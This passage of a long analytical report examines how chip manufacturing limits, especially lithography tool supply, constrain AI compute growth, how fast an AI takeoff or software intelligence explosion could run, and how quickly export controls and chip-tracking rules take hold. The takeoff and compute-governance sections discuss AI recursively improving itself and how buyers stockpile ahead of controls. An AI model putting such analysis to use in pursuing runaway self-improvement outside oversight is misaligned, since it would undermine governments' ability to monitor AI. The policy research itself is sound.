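Chipmakers could also go back to processes that don't need EUV. Nvidia's A100 used one such 7-nanometre process, and Chinese firms make 7-nanometre chips with DUV tools, which need several exposures to print what EUV prints in one. Patel's interviewer suggested that the world might have as much 7-nanometre capacity as 3-nanometre capacity, about 150,000 wafers a month. He thought this could add 50 or 100 gigawatts if each wafer provided half as much computing power as a 3-nanometre wafer.

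Patel's own wafer counts imply a much smaller number. A gigawatt takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so at half the performance it would take 110,000 wafers. At 150,000 wafers a month, 7-nanometre fabs could supply about 16 gigawatts a year, 8% of the ceiling, and only if all the fabs' current customers gave up their wafers. Adding 50 gigawatts would take roughly three times that capacity, mostly in new fabs. Those fabs would need DUV tools, which are also in demand. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced kind in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% for 2027, the same increase as for EUV.

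Patel objects for a different reason. A large model runs across many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip but only about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips. Smaller transistors let a designer put more of the model on each chip, so the disadvantage of old processes is larger than the difference in arithmetic speed. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two large Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the older H100s when each user gets 100 tokens a second. But Patel notes that both chips are made on the same generation of process, so the gain came from design and networking, and designers could carry some of it back to 7 nanometres. Old processes look like a modest supplement that becomes worth using if compute gets expensive enough.

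Changes to memory could save more exposures, but they would come later. Memory makers hope to stack storage cells vertically in a design called 3D DRAM, which would store many more bits per exposure. If it doubled the bits per exposure, a gigawatt would need about 1.6 million exposures instead of 2 million, and the ceiling would rise by a quarter. Even if memory needed no EUV, the ceiling would be only about 1.7 times as high, because most exposures go into logic. Patel thinks 3D DRAM will very likely happen, but only at the end of the decade or early in the next one, and existing memory fabs would need extensive refitting.

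He considers a simple replacement for EUV by 2030 very unlikely. Several companies want to use particle accelerators to produce the light, some at even shorter wavelengths. This approach could eventually matter a great deal, but the machines are huge and complicated. ASML had EUV light working in the early 2010s, but its tools entered high-volume production only around 2020.

Chinese toolmakers will also need a long time to turn a working machine into a reliable product. Patel expects them to make their own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he says that number is a wild guess. He thinks they'll have working EUV tools by then but won't be able to make many. Since China can't buy EUV tools from ASML, its own tools would mostly ease a shortage within China.

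### Which kind of cap this is

The supply of lithography tools does not cap the total amount of AI compute in the world. EUV tools last a decade or more, and each one processes new wafers every year, so the stock of chips would keep growing quickly even if ASML never delivered another tool.

The supply of lithography tools comes close to setting a hard cap on how many new chips can be made in a single year. If AI needed 1,340 tools by the end of 2030, no amount of money could get them into fabs in time. That would take about 1,000 new tools in the four years after 2026, while ASML's plan provides about 415 and 30% growth every year provides about 525. The cap could be off by perhaps a factor of two in either direction, mostly because nobody knows what share of the tools AI will get. It is also too high to matter before about 2028, when a shortage of clean rooms may still be the tighter limit.

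Over a longer period the tools limit growth, because once AI uses most of them, its growth depends on new deliveries and better chips. At 110 tools a year, the world's total grows about 17% in 2030. If compute per exposure also rises 1.3×, AI compute would grow about 1.5× that year. ASML could raise that rate by expanding faster, but it would have to start years ahead and keep expanding, since the percentage growth in tools falls every year that its output stays flat.

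## What chip limits imply for the speed of an AI takeoff

Slower growth in chip output would matter a great deal if AI took ten years to go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and much less if it took one. Forecasters disagree about the length of this period, called the takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures it from when an AI can fully automate software engineering to when an AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The group expects this to take 1.5 years at full speed, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

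*What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, presents an early formal model of takeoff. It defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson guessed that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is the chips' computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. More chips and better software both increase effective compute, and Davidson's later work for the research group Forethought examines whether better software alone could be enough.

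### Feedback loops and their delays

AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, chip designs or chip factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. The table uses the lead times from earlier sections to estimate how often each of these feedback loops could run.

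| What AI improves | What has to happen before it helps | Delay | Full trips in 18 months | Full trips in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Test the idea, then train or update a model | Up to about 3 months | 6 or more | 20 or more |
| Chip designs | Design the chip, make it in an existing fab, install it | About 2 years | 0 | 2 |
| Chip factories | Build, equip and ramp up a fab | 3–5 years | 0 | 1 |

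*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the time taken by each round of AI progress as a key quantity. It compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder every round but has to cross the room each time. Many models of takeoff treat growth as continuous, and some of them reach infinite ability on a particular date. If progress comes in separate rounds that each add a finite amount, that can't happen unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

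Better AI also creates a feedback loop by earning more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this loop in their model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and assume that compute grows in proportion to the money available. That assumption is reasonable for one small buyer, but when every fab is full, extra money mostly raises prices or takes chips away from other buyers. For the industry as a whole, this loop can therefore add compute only as fast as factories can make chips.

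### How much compute a short takeoff could add

Suppose a takeoff begins at the end of 2026, when the earlier projection puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 43 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how many times larger the stock would be when the takeoff ends. The middle column assumes output grows 2.1× a year, the rate lithography tools would allow if AI got all of them.

| Length of takeoff | Chip output stays at the 2026 level | Output grows 2.1× a year | Output grows 2.5× a year |
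|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.9× | 3.4× | 4.1× |
| 3 years | 2.9× | 11× | 16× |
| 5 years | 4.1× | 49× | 102× |

The fastest path gives only about twice as much compute over 18 months as a path on which chipmakers never expand again, but 25 times as much over five years.

Almost all the chips in the first row come from existing orders or fabs. A fab that TSMC approved at the start of that takeoff would still be under construction when it ended. In a five-year takeoff, fabs approved at the start could run at full output for at most the last two years.

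Even without new fabs, a single developer could get much more compute during a short takeoff by outbidding others for chips or by moving chips from serving customers to its own research. However, it could do each of these only once.

A developer might already have enough chips to run the AI researchers, too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI agent used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours, so those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power than today's models. If the estimate is even roughly right, research labour would no longer be scarce, and the remaining question would be what those researchers could achieve without more chips for their experiments.

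### Can software speed up while the chips stay fixed?

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labour, with all three set to 1 today. $\alpha$ is the share of progress that depends on compute at the start, so 1% more compute speeds up research by $\alpha$%. $\rho$ sets how easily labour replaces compute. If $\rho$ is zero or above, enough labour can always make up for missing compute, but below zero the two are complements, and each is worth little without the other.

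When $\rho$ is negative, $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, only the first term is left, and the pace can never exceed

$$\alpha^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, unlimited labour speeds up software progress by a factor of at most 3.3 if $\rho$ is −1, 20 if it is −0.4, and 410 if it is −0.2. The next table shows how quickly the pace approaches these limits.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
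|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.7× | 3.9× | 4.5× | 5.0× |
| 100× | 3.3× | 9.2× | 15× | 25× |
| 1,000× | 3.3× | 14× | 41× | 126× |
| 1,000,000× | 3.3× | 20× | 207× | 15,800× |
| Unlimited | 3.3× | 20× | 410× | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises in proportion to a developer's experimental compute. If research labour becomes nearly free and $\rho$ is well below zero, chip supply would therefore also determine how fast software improves.

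Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software-only explosion. No good estimate of $\rho$ existed for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where the relationship between labour and machinery corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient.

The ceilings also depend heavily on the weight $\alpha$. Davidson uses 0.5, which lowers the three ceilings to 2, 6 and 32. Even these may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its effect on output, which puts $\alpha$ nearer two-thirds and lowers the ceilings to 1.5, 2.8 and 7.6.

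Software progress also wouldn't necessarily stay at its top pace. New ideas get harder to find, and in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software quality makes the next about twice as hard. Suppose software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, the figure they use, and progress jumps on the first day to a ceiling of 20 times its current pace. Software would then improve about 38-fold in the first year instead of about 6-fold. But if compute and labour stayed fixed after that, each later year would add only about 37 times the starting level, which is a smaller and smaller share of the growing total. Within about two and a half years, software would be behind where the old trend, with its growing inputs, would have taken it.

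### Davidson's case for a late bottleneck

Davidson accepts the formula as a starting point but doubts the estimates of $\rho$ borrowed from the wider economy. These range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff would multiply research labour by thousands. They are also based on the number of workers and don't account for workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

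Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. Researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. A washing-machine factory could not gain nearly as much from more thinking. Davidson finds it implausible that the top speed is below ten times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below thirty times. With his $\alpha$, this means that $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He based this judgment partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

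A more specific argument is that researchers use compute to run experiments, which need less of it as software improves. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so experiments aren't the fixed input that the formula assumes.

Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, because many ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. Better algorithms don't let developers run more of these experiments, since developers use the savings to train a more capable frontier model. Davidson answers that software progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell as the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against a very strict limit, but the research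 workforce at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year in recent years, which could have hidden a milder limit.

There may be several routes to better AI, such as new training data or better tools built around existing models. Developers will use whichever needs the least compute, so a chip bottleneck has to block all of them to limit the speed of a takeoff.

Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion early, but might once research labour had grown 100,000-fold. The table supports the first part, because at 100 times today's labour the pace for $\rho = -0.2$ is over half of what it would be with no ceiling. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year with no extra hardware. By that definition, software progress could speed up tenfold without an explosion.

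### What AI companies' own choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can replace research labour from AI companies' behaviour rather than from manufacturing data. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over the decade to 2024. If compute can replace labour, companies should have used far more compute per researcher as a result. They compared the relative price of compute with the amount used per researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data.

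The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. They are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the basic version, $\sigma$ was 2.58, meaning that when researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per researcher.

The other version counts experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the cost of each such experiment rose, even relative to salaries. The estimate for $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

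The two results have different implications for a takeoff. With $\sigma$ above 1, software can improve explosively with a fixed supply of chips if gains in research labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With $\sigma$ below 1, an explosion is possible only if new ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed team of human researchers could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

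The data behind the second version are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and much of the fit is mechanical because the same training-compute series appears on both sides of the equation. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if it stayed constant over time, but a changing ratio could badly distort it, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

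The basic version's estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, $\sigma$ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, and in practice it nearly is, because a $\sigma$ of 0.89 corresponds to a $\rho$ of −0.12, which with $\alpha = 0.3$ puts the ceiling above 20,000. Only a $\sigma$ well below 1 would make chips a serious limit early in a takeoff.

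Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small runs, and more research might improve those predictions. Some theorists leave compute limits out of their models. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the question of when AI can replace human thinking, and notes that experimental compute could still hold progress back.

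### How fast software improves now

Estimates of software progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of about 3× a year for the main training phase alone and 3.5× for all methods, along with a 2026 estimate of 10×. Another study they cite found 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× for models of frontier size. The estimates differ partly because some leave out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. On the simplest measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

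In Davidson's 2023 framework, a three-year takeoff needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. If chips follow the 2.5×-a-year path for three years and a developer's largest training run grows with the total stock, hardware provides 16× and software, improving at 3.5× a year, provides another 43×. Together they come to about 700×. The remaining factor of about 14 would have to come from faster software progress, unless the developer put a larger share of its chips into the run.

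Whether software can accelerate by that much depends on the returns to research effort, $r$. Chan and colleagues define it so that, after AI has taken over all the research, progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows if $r$ is below 1. A study of three fields of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with very wide margins of error. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

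This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. The estimates of $r$ also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some apparent software progress may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains at high training compute but only small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and compute. If compute stops at 100 units, better software raises capability only until software quality reaches 100, after which capability stays at 10,000.

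They also work out how close current AI is to accelerating its own progress without more compute or researchers. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort from better AI} \times \text{gain in AI from better software} > 1.$$

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one must be at least 0.15. That means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

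Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so their estimate implies a compounding gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

### AI that needs fewer experiments

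*TasteVal*, a benchmark study by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measured how efficiently AI uses experimental compute, which earlier work had left to guesswork. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use a single H100 for at most 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and kept the best human attempt on each task.

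The main measure is how much less compute an AI needs to match an expert's result. An AI that reaches the result in 20 hours instead of 40 scores 2×, the same benefit as running the experiments on a chip twice as fast. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15× to 4.37×. The leading score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

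A gain of 2.3× equals about 11 months of growth in chip supply at 2.5× a year. Doubling every three months would multiply the value of experimental compute 16-fold in a year, far faster than any fab expansion could. In the formula above, this would raise $K$, and therefore the ceiling, without any new chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The chance that better choices of experiment alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, too soon for any fab approved now to have much effect. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

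The extrapolation assumes that the trend carries over to real research at frontier scale, but it may not. The tasks ran on one chip and came with a clean, quick score, whereas real researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the AI's advantage roughly halved, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

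The models' ability to reach a given score cheaply also improved much faster than their ability to beat it. Measured by the final score, progress has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. The final score may matter more at the frontier, where researchers are trying to get results that nobody has had yet.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea of the kind they label "invented". The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no invented ideas either, so the tasks may not require them.

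TasteVal gives the AI its research problem, and models seem weaker at choosing problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models which of two safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. If people still have to choose the problems, the AI's efficient use of compute would speed up only part of the work.

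### If progress slows after 2028

If software progress turns out to need more chips, the speed of the takeoff will depend on how fast chips arrive. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes a financial case that compute growth will fall sharply at the end of the decade. Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55× a year, because their cost grew 2.35× a year and compute per dollar grew about 1.4× to 1.5× a year. A system on this path would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he finds plausible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success.

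Once spending stops growing, the largest training systems will grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which is 1.4× a year. They would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that at the slower rate would take until about 2050. Nesov adds that developers will have used up most of the natural text for training by then, so the second increase would probably bring smaller gains.

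Readers of the post disputed how sharp the slowdown would be. One estimated growth of about 1.56× a year, from 1.3× more chip production and 1.2× better hardware, and suggested that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once spending slowed. Nesov replied that even eliminating those margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three years.

The funding part of the argument looks weaker now than it did in 2025. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, though that covers many companies and data centres, not one training system. The factory part looks stronger, because fabs and lithography tools would slow growth even if investors kept paying. If AI gets between half and all of the lithography tools, they would allow growth of about 1.8× to 2.1× a year, which is lower than 3.55× but well above 1.4×.

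If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows 3.55× a year, the forecasting model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker implies that it would double about every 12 months if compute grew 2.1× a year, and every 26 months at 1.4×. Doublings have been faster since 2024, taking about three months according to Chan and colleagues, so the slowdown might start from a faster pace.

AI progress would probably slow later than compute growth. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if all growth in chips and staff stopped, the rate of software progress would take two or three years to halve, as companies learned to use what they had more efficiently. On that guess, if compute growth fell sharply in 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032. A takeoff that began before 2029 could be over by then.

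Chips would also limit how developers could use a more capable AI. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), physical compute doesn't directly weaken the software loop, but it determines which of the resulting capabilities a company can deploy. A developer might therefore train an AI that far exceeds human researchers but be able to run only a few copies, which would delay its effects on the rest of the economy more than its effects on research.

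### Could AI shorten the wait for chips?

AI can help soonest with chip design, because improving a design requires no new construction. Chan and colleagues note that AI already contributes to some of this work. If AI cut the design stage from a year or more to a month, and the later stages took as long as they do now, the loop would shrink from about two years to about nine months and would run twice in an 18-month takeoff.

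A new design improves only the chips that fabs make after it arrives. Suppose AI-designed chips that do twice as much work per wafer arrive nine months into the takeoff, and output otherwise follows the 2.5× path. At 18 months the stock would be about 6 times its starting size instead of 4. This gain is large for a hardware loop but small next to the thousandfold changes that advocates of a software explosion expect.

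AI could also help existing factories produce more, because finding out why chips fail is largely a matter of analysing data. For example, if each layer of a twelve-layer memory stack succeeded 99% of the time instead of 98%, the stack's yield would rise from 78% to 89%, giving 13% more memory from the same wafers. But the AI tools that TSMC has put into its fabs have raised productivity by only 1–2% so far.

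New fabs would be harder to speed up, because much of the time goes into pouring concrete, installing tools and waiting for suppliers. AI could shorten the one to two years it takes to ramp up to full output by finding faults sooner, and it could handle permit applications and scheduling. If it halved the ramp but did nothing for construction, TSMC's three to five years for a new fab would become two and a half to four. Shortening construction would take robots, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possibility. Companies would first have to build those robots in large numbers, and ASML would still depend on Zeiss for the mirrors in its lithography machines.

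## What supply delays mean for policies that act through chips

Because so few companies make chips, governments can slow, steer or monitor AI development by controlling chips, counting them or setting conditions on access to them. This is called compute governance. The supply delays that slow the growth of AI compute also affect how soon such a policy starts to work, how much of the world's compute it reaches and how easily companies can prepare for it.

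### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Two developers can't use the same chip at once, so a government can keep one of them from using it. Algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so they are much harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried to limit access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

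The concentrated supply chain makes control easier still, because a government with influence over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML has a say in where most advanced AI chips go. Long lead times help too, because new companies can't quickly open leading-edge fabs to supply buyers who have been cut off.

Governments can regulate AI through chips in several ways. Export controls limit which countries can buy chips, HBM or the tools that make them. Compute thresholds attach duties, such as reporting or safety testing, to models trained with more than a set number of operations. A chip registry would record who owns each chip, and controls built into the chip could confirm its location. Limits on new fabs or on the size of training runs are so far only proposals. Governments mostly encourage new fabs. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into chip manufacturing subsidies,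 by Sastry and colleagues' count.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States has used export controls more than any other lever. It stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and added HBM in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

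The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls by remotely using chips in data centres abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which need roughly a megawatt of power. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

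Congress may go further. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed them too, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). They were not yet law on 5 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

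- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and similar chips to China for at least 18 months. At present the government allows the older H200 into China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

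President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made American companies report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold. It presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose "systemic risks" and places extra duties on their developers.

### How fast a rule for new chips takes hold

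Many rules apply only to chips sold after a certain date, because it is hard to add a tracking device to a chip already running in a data centre. Such a rule covers a growing share of the world's compute as data centres add new chips.

Suppose the stock of AI compute multiplies by $g$ each year and nobody retires any chips. After $t$ years the stock is $g^t$ times its original size, and the chips that the rule doesn't cover still amount to 1. The covered share is therefore

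$$1 - \frac{1}{g^t}.$$

| Yearly growth of the stock | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 years |
| 2.1× | 52% | 77% | 89% | 3.1 years |
| 1.5× | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 years |

The middle row uses the growth in chip output that lithography tools would allow if they were all used to make AI chips. A slowdown in chip supply gives governments more time before AI becomes very powerful, but it weakens any rule that works by replacing old chips with new ones.

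Retiring old chips would speed up coverage a little. If owners scrapped a tenth of their old chips each year while the total stock grew 1.5× a year, the rule would cover 64% of the stock after two years instead of 56%. But owners keep old chips longer when new ones are scarce, as OpenAI has done with its Nvidia chips from 2020. A shortage therefore slows coverage both by reducing the number of new chips and by keeping old ones in use.

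The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power, at about 1.56× a year by the earlier estimate. After two years, the rule therefore covers only 59% of chips, although those chips provide 84% of the compute. Inspectors trying to find every untracked chip would still have many to look for.

The Chip Security Act would lose more time because of its deadline. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to require the new security features. If the bill becomes law this month and the department uses the whole year, the requirement will start at the end of 2027. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5× a year, a rule on all new chips starting then would cover 60% of the stock at the end of 2028, compared with 84% if it started immediately.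 But the bill applies only to exported chips, so if about 72% of new AI compute keeps going to the United States, it would cover only about 17% of the stock by that date.

Rules about how people use chips can work much faster because they apply to chips already installed. The November rule partly works this way, since it applies when an owner later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, even if the original sale was legal. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable, so the rule's application to old chips may be challenged in court.

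### Buying ahead of a ban

Buyers who expect a ban can stock up before it starts, as Huawei did in 2020. Among the responses to the 2022 rules, Sastry and colleagues mention 2023 reports that China was amassing chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls.

Chinese companies may have bought a large amount of HBM before the December 2024 ban. Epoch AI estimates that buyers outside the four largest chip designers bought more than a third of the HBM sold in the fourth quarter of 2024, compared with about 3% a year later, though not all of these buyers were Chinese. If HBM sales that quarter were $5 billion, for example, a third of that at $12–15 a gigabyte would buy enough for well over a million chips with as much memory as an H100. A stockpile of that size could have let Chinese chipmakers keep making AI chips for some time after the ban.

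How long a reserve lasts depends on how fast its owner's needs grow. If a company has a reserve worth $k$ years of its current use, and its use multiplies by $G$ each year, the reserve lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + k\ln G)}{\ln G}$$

years. A two-year reserve lasts two years if use stays flat, about a year and a half if use grows 1.5× a year, and just over a year at 2.5×. Fast growth therefore makes stockpiling less useful, just as it makes rules for new chips take hold sooner.

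How long a product stays useful also matters. A chipmaker can use a unit of HBM only once, when it builds the memory into a chip. An AI chip keeps working for years, although newer chips soon outclass it. A lithography tool can make chips for a decade or more, so a country that buys 20 extra tools before a ban gains their output every year they run.

Long lead times make it harder to stockpile before a ban. A company that ordered a new lithography tool when the MATCH Act was added to the defence bill in July 2026 would probably get it in 2027 or later, possibly after the ban had started. Stockpiling works best when suppliers already have the goods in stock, as many do in a glut. It worked for HBM in 2024 partly because AI chip designers hadn't yet bought nearly all of the supply.

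Governments can give less notice. BIS announced the November rule four days before it took effect, and allowed 30 days for some shipments already in transit. The three bills have been public since at least July, so buyers have had five months to prepare. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. By then, affected companies will have had more than 15 months to buy what they expect to lose.

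Rules that take effect without warning also have drawbacks. Companies can't comment on a rule before it applies to them, and honest buyers may find their orders held up. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it came into force.

### Controls on chips, memory and tools

How soon an export control starts to limit a country's AI compute depends on how far up the supply chain the control applies. The table adds up the production times from earlier sections and leaves out stockpiles.

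| Control | Time until it reduces new compute | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on renting chips | Weeks to a few months | Existing contracts |
| Chip sales | About 3 months | Installation |
| HBM sales | About 5 months | Packaging, then installation |
| Tool sales | 14–20 months | Tool installation, chip production |
| Building of new fabs | 3–5 years | Construction and ramp-up |

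The formula for the covered share also describes the effect of a ban on chip sales. A country that gets no new chips keeps its old stock while everyone else's grows. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, after 18 months the country would have about a quarter of the compute it would have had if it had kept pace. At 1.5× a year, it would have 54%. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month minimum would therefore matter much more during rapid growth. The real gap would be smaller, because China makes its own AI chips and can still buy less advanced ones. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from such sales in its latest quarter.

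A ban on tools takes effect more slowly. Suppose a country's chipmakers would have expanded output 20% a year without the ban, and new tools take a year to start producing. The ban has no effect on output in the first year. After two years, output of new chips is 17% lower than it would have been, after three years 31% lower, and after five years 52% lower. The effect on the total stock of chips comes later still. In a takeoff that lasted only a year or two, a tool ban that started at the same time would have almost no effect.

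Export controls on chipmaking tools matter more over the long run than controls on chips, because they stop a country from making its own replacements for the chips it can't buy. They are also easier to enforce. ASML has to reassemble each EUV tool at the customer's fab, so it would be hard to divert one without ASML noticing. AI chips are easier to divert because they are small and there are millions of them.

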